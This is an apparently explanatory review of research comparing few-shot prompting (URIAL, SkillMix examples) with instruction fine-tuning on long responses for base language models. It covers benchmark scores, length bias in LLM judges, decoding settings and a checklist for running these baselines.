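| Random SkillMix examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
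|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

Ten examples give nearly all of the benefit. Even three random SkillMix examples do better than URIAL's three, which score 8.2% and 7.3%. This weakens the case that URIAL's examples are especially effective, although the two sets are about equal on MT-Bench for Mistral. The quality of the examples also matters, since three random ones from Evol-Instruct did worse than URIAL's on MT-Bench.

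The researchers also tried choosing the extra examples by their effect on the score, using a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step without going back:

1. Draw 100 random examples from SkillMix.
2. Add each one separately to URIAL's three, and run MT-Bench on the resulting prompt with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.
3. Keep the example with the highest first-turn score.
4. Discard weak candidates, then repeat the process for a fifth and a sixth example.

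They then scored the chosen prompts again with GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge. The first added example raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, closing half the gap to its instruct version. Two more brought it to 7.81. Mistral-7B-v0.2 went from 7.00 to 7.52 with one added example and gained nothing from the next two.

A single well-chosen example can therefore match or beat dozens of random ones on MT-Bench, though the gains carry over less reliably to AlpacaEval and other base models. The search also takes a lot of compute. The first round alone requires 8,000 first-turn answers, because the model must answer 80 questions with each of the 100 prompts. With two added examples found by searching Evol-Instruct instead of SkillMix, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 7.69, higher than with any prompt from the SkillMix search. Yet random Evol-Instruct examples are clearly worse than random SkillMix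 examples, so a dataset's average quality is a poor predictor of how good its best examples are.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Comparing URIAL with an instruct model is somewhat unfair to prompting, because instruct models are trained on far more data. Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the two base models on random SkillMix sets of the same sizes as those they had put in the prompt, and on larger sets up to all 4,000 pairs. They made six passes over the small sets, which comes to about 38 weight updates for 50 examples at a batch size of 8.

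On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning had almost the same first-turn scores up to 50 examples, the most that fit in the model's context window. Fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. The researchers kept each model's learning rate the same for every dataset size, so better-tuned training might narrow prompting's lead on Llama.

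On the second turn, however, fine-tuning did better than prompting on both models and generally improved with more data, even though every training example had only one turn. Prompting got worse as the researchers added examples, and eventually did worse than the base model with no examples in its prompt.

Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning generalises better to situations unlike the examples, but studies of other tasks do not support this as a general rule. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that prompting often generalised more flexibly. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with exact grammar rules. Fine-tuning was better on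 new text of the same kind as the examples, but the methods were equally good on text of a different kind. The advantage Zhao and colleagues found may therefore be specific to conversation.

The methods can also be combined. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) first trained a model to reproduce the internal activity that examples in a prompt cause, then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. This made the model more accurate on 12 benchmarks than ordinary fine-tuning alone did, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

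### Examples with a second turn

URIAL handles a conversation by adding each earlier question and answer to the prompt as another pair. Its original examples are all separate questions, so nothing in the prompt shows the model how to use an earlier answer. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each example, much as the LIMA team had added dialogues to its training data.

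| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second turn | Llama-3.1-8B, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Original URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two-turn examples | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| Original URIAL and three two-turn SkillMix examples, under separate headings | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Instruct model, no examples | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The two-turn version of URIAL recovers nearly half of Llama-3.1-8B's shortfall but hardly helps Mistral. Adding three two-turn SkillMix examples works better for both, particularly with a heading that separates them from the single-turn ones. Using six instead of three brings no improvement. The second-turn weakness is thus partly due to URIAL's examples, but even the best of these prompts remains about a point behind the instruct models.

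### Changes in the token probabilities

Zhao and colleagues also looked at how far each method moves a model away from its original predictions. They measured this with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

KL = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every possible token t, and P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities the two models give it. The result is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. The researchers used Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 25 SkillMix responses, and had each model predict every token from the question and the preceding part of the response.

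With URIAL in the prompt, the predictions differed from the base model's for the first few tokens, then became almost identical. After fine-tuning on three examples, the difference persisted throughout the response, and was larger after fine-tuning on 4,000. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that base and instruct models differ most at the start of an answer.

Twenty-five responses from one dataset and one base model are a small sample. The pattern is more credible because Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, found a similar one for prompting, using 100 conversations and Llama-2-7B. But as in Lin and colleagues' comparison, the base model is continuing an answer it did not begin, so the small later differences do not mean that the prompt has little effect on a whole answer.

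### Small models and other languages

Prompting would be especially useful in languages with few instruction datasets. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested URIAL in English, French, Spanish and Basque, and compared models of different sizes in English. They used Lin and colleagues' test set, with a GPT-4 model grading answers from 1 to 5. These are the English averages, leaving out safety:

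| Base model | No examples | URIAL | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL does much worse on the two small models, averaging 2.83 against 3.74 for their instruct versions. On the two larger models, it averages 4.06 against 4.45. With URIAL, Llama-3.2-1B also produced an unusable answer 13.4% of the time, either writing unrequested code or failing to stop.

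The model family also makes a large difference. URIAL almost matches the instruct version of EuroLLM-9B, a model built for European languages. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that EuroLLM's developers did not use preference training, whereas Meta did for Llama. Examples in a prompt may therefore be a fair substitute for instruction fine-tuning and a poor one for preference training, but the two families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

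URIAL fell further behind the instruct models outside English. Averaged over English, French and Spanish, it scored 3.98 on the two larger models, while the instruct versions scored 4.45, the same as their English average. In Basque, a version of Llama adapted to the language scored 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 after instruction training.

More examples often helped, but the best number varied. EuroLLM-9B slightly outperformed its instruct version in English with 12 examples, whereas Llama-3.2-1B did best with 6. EuroLLM-1.7B performed badly with 24, probably because the examples did not fit properly in its 4,096-token window.

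### Running costs and the choice of method

Long prompts have a cost that fine-tuning avoids. About 50 SkillMix examples fill Mistral-7B-v0.2's window of 32,000 tokens, which gives a rough size for each:

32,000 / 50 = 640 tokens per example

640 × 30 = 19,200 tokens per query

The true figure is a little lower, because the question and the answer must also fit in the window. Lin and colleagues' three-example prompt takes only 1,011 tokens. Since most of the gain comes from the first ten examples, a prompt of about 6,400 tokens is usually a better choice than one of 19,200.

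A server can process a fixed prompt once and store the result, as Lin and colleagues suggest. This avoids most of the repeated work, but the stored data takes up memory, and the model still uses it to generate every token. Liu and colleagues reduced this overhead by removing the examples after the first ten tokens of the answer, while keeping some of the internal activity the examples had produced. In one comparison, this made generation 5.45 times faster than ordinary prompting.

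If a good instruct version of the model exists, it is normally the best choice for an assistant. Adding URIAL to it is a mistake. Over three runs, URIAL lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's first-turn score from 7.92 to 7.58 and its second-turn score from 7.18 to 6.48.

Prompting makes the most sense for someone who has only a base model, fewer than about 50 good examples, and mostly single questions to answer. It also suits tasks that change often and models too large to fine-tune cheaply. Lin and colleagues suggest using it to check a base model's progress during pre-training, when fine-tuning every intermediate version would be slow.

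Fine-tuning is the better choice for longer conversations, for very small models, and when thousands of examples are available. It also becomes cheaper than a long prompt once the model handles enough queries to recover the cost of training. *In-context learning proves competitive with LLM fine-tuning when data is scarce*, an article on the news site The Decoder, suggests starting with examples in the prompt and fine-tuning later. That is sensible for a new application, because the same examples can be used for both.

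## Checking that a better score means a better model

A model trained on long responses learns to write long answers, so length bias might raise the scores for longest-1k even if the model is no better. Scores for prompting may also be misleading, because they depend heavily on the decoding settings and because Zhao and colleagues chose some prompt examples using the same benchmark on which they reported the results.

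### Answer lengths on AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the answers of the models in the first paper had these average lengths, in characters:

| Base model | Full Alpaca | LIMA | Longest-1k | Longest-1k, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 586 | 1,360 | 1,810 | 1,732 |
| Mistral-7B | 450 | 1,197 | 937 | 1,170 |
| Llama-2-13B | 556 | 1,097 | 1,104 | 1,646 |

The longest-1k models write two to three times as much as the models trained on full Alpaca, so length bias could explain some or all of their advantage. The comparison with LIMA is more informative. On Llama-2-7B, longest-1k's answers are a third longer than LIMA's, and its win rate is slightly higher. On Mistral-7B, its answers are about a fifth shorter, but its win rate is still higher, at 7.13% to 6.76%. Both judges also preferred it to LIMA in direct comparisons on Mistral-7B, where its answers were again shorter. On Llama-2-13B,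 the lengths are almost equal, and LIMA scores higher.

Length therefore doesn't explain the results against LIMA, though the leads in both directions are small. The evidence is stronger for the refined dataset. On Mistral-7B, the refined version's answers are about as long as LIMA's, but its win rate is 11.74%.

Average length also doesn't measure the content of the answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the Llama-2-7B model trained on LIMA listed the same restaurant several times for a single day and never reached the fifth day. The longest-1k model covered all five days but recommended a cheese that does not exist.

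### The researchers' own checks

The most direct way to test for length bias is to compare answers of the same length. Zhao and colleagues prevented the Llama-2-7B models trained on full Alpaca and AlpaGasus from producing the token that ends an answer until they had written 150 tokens. This made their answers about as long as those of longest-1k, but longest-1k still clearly won when GPT-4 and PaLM-2 judged the answers. Extra words alone are therefore not enough to win. The test is somewhat unfair to the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models, though, because a model forced to keep writing after finishing its answer will probably add padding.

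Asking for a particular length in the prompt is a more natural way to control it. This did not work with Llama-2-7B, so the researchers used Mistral-7B. They asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to 197 tokens on average, against 184 for longest-1k. In a second comparison, they lengthened AlpaGasus's answers to 143 tokens and shortened longest-1k's to 158 by asking longest-1k for as few words as possible. Longest-1k won both comparisons with both judges. These results are the best evidence in the paper that length alone does not explain longest-1k's wins, particularly the first comparison, in which its answers were slightly shorter. Neither comparison included LIMA.

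Another check was to double the limit on answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. For the refined Llama-2-7B model with NEFTune, the average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, while the win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a higher limit changes only the answers that had reached the old one. At roughly four characters per token, an answer that ran on to the new limit would gain about 8,000 characters, so a small share of such answers could account for the whole increase:

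677 / (2,048 × 4) ≈ 8%

These are probably answers that failed to stop. The result suggests that the judge does not reward them, but it does not show whether the judge scores an ordinary answer of 1,800 characters higher than one of 600.

The researchers also followed the same model through training. After an early phase, its answers became shorter while its win rate kept rising, so longer answers don't explain the later gains. But this compares the model only with earlier versions of itself, and its final answers are still about three times as long as those of the full-Alpaca model.

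### Human preferences and knowledge tests

Zhao and colleagues collected 425 human preferences on 100 instructions drawn from their five test sets. Each person compared an answer from the longest-1k version of Llama-2-7B with one from the full-Alpaca version, and could choose either or call a tie. The researchers asked people to judge helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and to ignore length and an engaging tone. Longest-1k had a win rate of 71.0%.

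That is too far from 50% to be chance, even if the sample size is taken as the 100 instructions rather than the 425 votes. It shows that people, as well as LLM judges, prefer longest-1k to full Alpaca. It doesn't fully rule out length bias, because people can have this bias too, and telling them to ignore length may not remove it. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because they had found similar biases in people. The study also covers only the weakest competing dataset, so there is no human evidence that longest-1k beats LIMA or AlpaGasus.

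Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem, since a longer answer cannot earn more points. The researchers used four from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Winogrande (common-sense reasoning). They left out GSM8K because all the models did very badly on it. They also left out HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right continuation of a text, because some of its questions come from wikiHow articles that are also in LIMA's training data. This was reasonable, since LIMA's HellaSwag score was suspiciously high.

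The base model, Llama-2-7B, averaged 53.1% on the four tests. Longest-1k and AlpaGasus each scored about one point higher, LIMA reached 55.9%, and the refined version of longest-1k reached 56.4%. Fine-tuning on long responses did not hurt performance on these tests, but the unrefined longest-1k scored lower than LIMA.

The refined version's improvement is also narrow and does not look like a general increase in knowledge. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 39.0% to 49.6%, which accounts for about four fifths of the total gain. MMLU rose by only 0.3 points, and Winogrande fell by 1.3.

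### Length-controlled scores

The first paper's AlpacaEval scores are win rates not corrected for response length. Later tests with the correction, such as Fu and colleagues' and Diddee and Ippolito's, have given conflicting results on whether choosing the longest responses beats random selection. *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SkillMix dataset, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 on subsets of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses. It also used WildBench, a benchmark with a wider range of tasks, on which a score of zero means parity with a reference model.

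| Training data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,002 pairs | 8.64 | 6.45 | −80.47 |
| 5,200 random pairs | 11.10 | 6.86 | −74.41 |
| 5,000 longest | 8.92 | 6.90 | −62.55 |
| 1,000 longest | 10.09 | 6.88 | −63.38 |

The 1,000 longest pairs still beat the full dataset after the length correction, so that part of the original finding holds. Their advantage over random pairs disappears on AlpacaEval, although the random set is five times as large. The longest pairs do clearly better on WildBench, but these scores do not include its optional length penalty.

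Another experiment by Kaur and colleagues shows how misleading plain win rates can be. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new responses for the 1,000 longest pairs, then compared the result with 1,000 of their own pairs, whose responses the same model had written. The longest pairs had a higher plain win rate, 35.23% to 33.87%, but a lower one after the length correction, 19.62% to 27.48%.

The correction for length is imperfect. Dubois and colleagues found that asking GPT-4-Turbo for detailed instead of concise answers raised its plain win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Its length-controlled rate rose less, from 41.9% to 51.6%, but ideally it would hardly have changed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled score from 23% to 29%. The correction may also be too strict for some purposes, because it removes credit for length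 even when the extra detail is useful.

Controlling for length does not correct for a judge's other preferences. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) warns that length-controlled scores may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs. Kaur and colleagues tested for this with Claude 3 Opus, a different developer's model, as the judge. It mostly kept the same ranking and gave their models even higher scores, so a GPT-4 bias towards such models does not seem to explain their results.

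A different approach is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) introduced AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that does this. Preference training still raised the models' scores on AdapAlpaca, but by less than on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the improvement was real but that answer length had exaggerated it.

Training settings can matter as much as length. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on LIMA and on the longest Alpaca pairs (longest-1k) under many different settings. Longest-1k looked better under some settings and LIMA under others. With LIMA's data alone, one group of settings beat another by 146 to 27, with 7 ties. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for both datasets, which is fair, but those settings may suit one dataset better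 than the other, so their narrow wins over LIMA are weak evidence about the data.

### Decoding settings

Prompting results depend on how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures give less probable tokens a better chance. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. A repetition penalty above 1 makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which helps stop base models from repeating themselves. URIAL uses a temperature of 0, a top-p of 1 (no restriction) and a repetition penalty of 1.15.

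With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench with no examples in its prompt, and 7.00 with URIAL. So the base model and the decoding settings account for most of the score that one might credit to URIAL's examples.

The first version of the paper, a preprint from May 2024, put the score with no examples at 2.93. Against that baseline, URIAL's three questions without their answers seemed to double the score, to 5.90, and even pairs with the wrong answers seemed to help. Zhao and colleagues added the decoding experiments in October 2024. In the final paper, the table that reports these prompts gives 6.52 for no examples, and all of the prompts make the model worse than that.

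The preprint's appendix lists the same temperature and penalty for this model, so the listed decoding settings don't explain why the baseline score changed. The scores for the prompts with URIAL's three examples are identical in the two versions. The original baseline run may have differed in a way the appendix doesn't mention, such as the prompt format or a missing penalty. The error in this one baseline made a loss look like a gain.

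The near-tie between URIAL and no examples may not extend beyond MT-Bench. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 2.92% with no examples and 11.98% with one random SkillMix example. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.99% to 8.66%. This may be because MT-Bench grades each answer by itself, so a plain but adequate answer can get a 6 or 7. On AlpacaEval, the same answer is compared with one from GPT-4-Turbo and will usually lose. SkillMix's examples, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote, may also lead the model to write in a style that the judge scores higher. Good decoding settings can make a base model's answers passable, but examples still seem to improve them considerably.

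### Choosing examples on the test

Luck affects every MT-Bench score, and the highest of the 100 in the first round of the greedy search is likely to have benefited from a good deal of it. The chosen example may also happen to suit MT-Bench's 80 questions. Using a different judge for the final scores reduces the risk of fitting the prompt to what one judge scores highly. But the questions were the same, so the final MT-Bench scores are probably too high.

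Zhao and colleagues checked for this by running the prompts on AlpacaEval and on two other base models, a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and the much larger Mixtral-8x22B. The examples below come from the search of Evol-Instruct on Mistral-7B-v0.2. "MT" is the first-turn MT-Bench score, and "AE" is the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate in percent.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, MT | Mistral-7B-v0.2, AE | Llama-2-7B, MT | Llama-2-7B, AE | Mixtral-8x22B, MT | Mixtral-8x22B, AE |
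|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.99 | 8.09 | 5.19 | 1.81 | 8.28 | 14.77 |
| One example added | 7.46 | 7.91 | 5.56 | 1.50 | 8.36 | 15.74 |
| Two added | 7.69 | 8.38 | 5.57 | 1.84 | 7.79 | 13.20 |
| Three added | 7.68 | 9.22 | 5.10 | 2.91 | 8.58 | 14.68 |

On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the first added example raised the MT-Bench score by 0.47 but slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. All three together added 1.13 points on AlpacaEval, so the search may have found something useful, but the best of these prompts still scored lower on that benchmark than a single random SkillMix example. On the other two models, scores rose and fell with no clear pattern. Anyone using this search should repeat it for each base model, choose the examples using one set of questions, and report results on another. Kaur and colleagues did something similar, using 100 separate questions to decide which saved version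 of each model to keep.

### Whether the benchmarks still separate models

Neither benchmark is a good way to rank today's leading models. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left little room for better models to score higher. AlpacaEval leaves more room, but a high score no longer requires a very capable model. Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 4,000 SkillMix examples and reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.76%, above Claude 3 Opus at 40.5% and Llama-3.1-405B at 39.3%. They acknowledge that their results "look stronger on paper than they actually are", because a model can win half its comparisons and still give unsuitable answers too often for real use. The standard judges are also much older and weaker than the best current models.

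Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods, as in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) and *SP^2DPO* (2026). This is a more suitable use, provided the models score well below the ceiling and share a base model. WildBench covers more coding and creative writing, and it distinguishes narrow losses from heavy ones. IFEval doesn't use LLM judges. For leading models, developers now rely more on long, difficult tasks with checkable results, such as writing software that has to pass tests.

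### A checklist for running either baseline

- For longest-1k, also train on 1,000 random pairs from the same dataset, and try several training settings for each selection.
- For prompting, run the base model with no examples under the same decoding settings. Publish those settings and the exact prompt format.
- Report average answer length and length-controlled win rates alongside plain ones.
- Choose examples, training settings and saved versions of the model on questions that are not in the final test.
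- Search the training data and prompt examples for test questions.
- Repeat each run. For one instruct model, the standard deviation of the first-turn MT-Bench score was between 0.06 and 0.17, so a gap of less than about 0.3 between two single runs means little.
- Add a second judge from another developer and at least one test that needs no judge, then read a sample of the answers.
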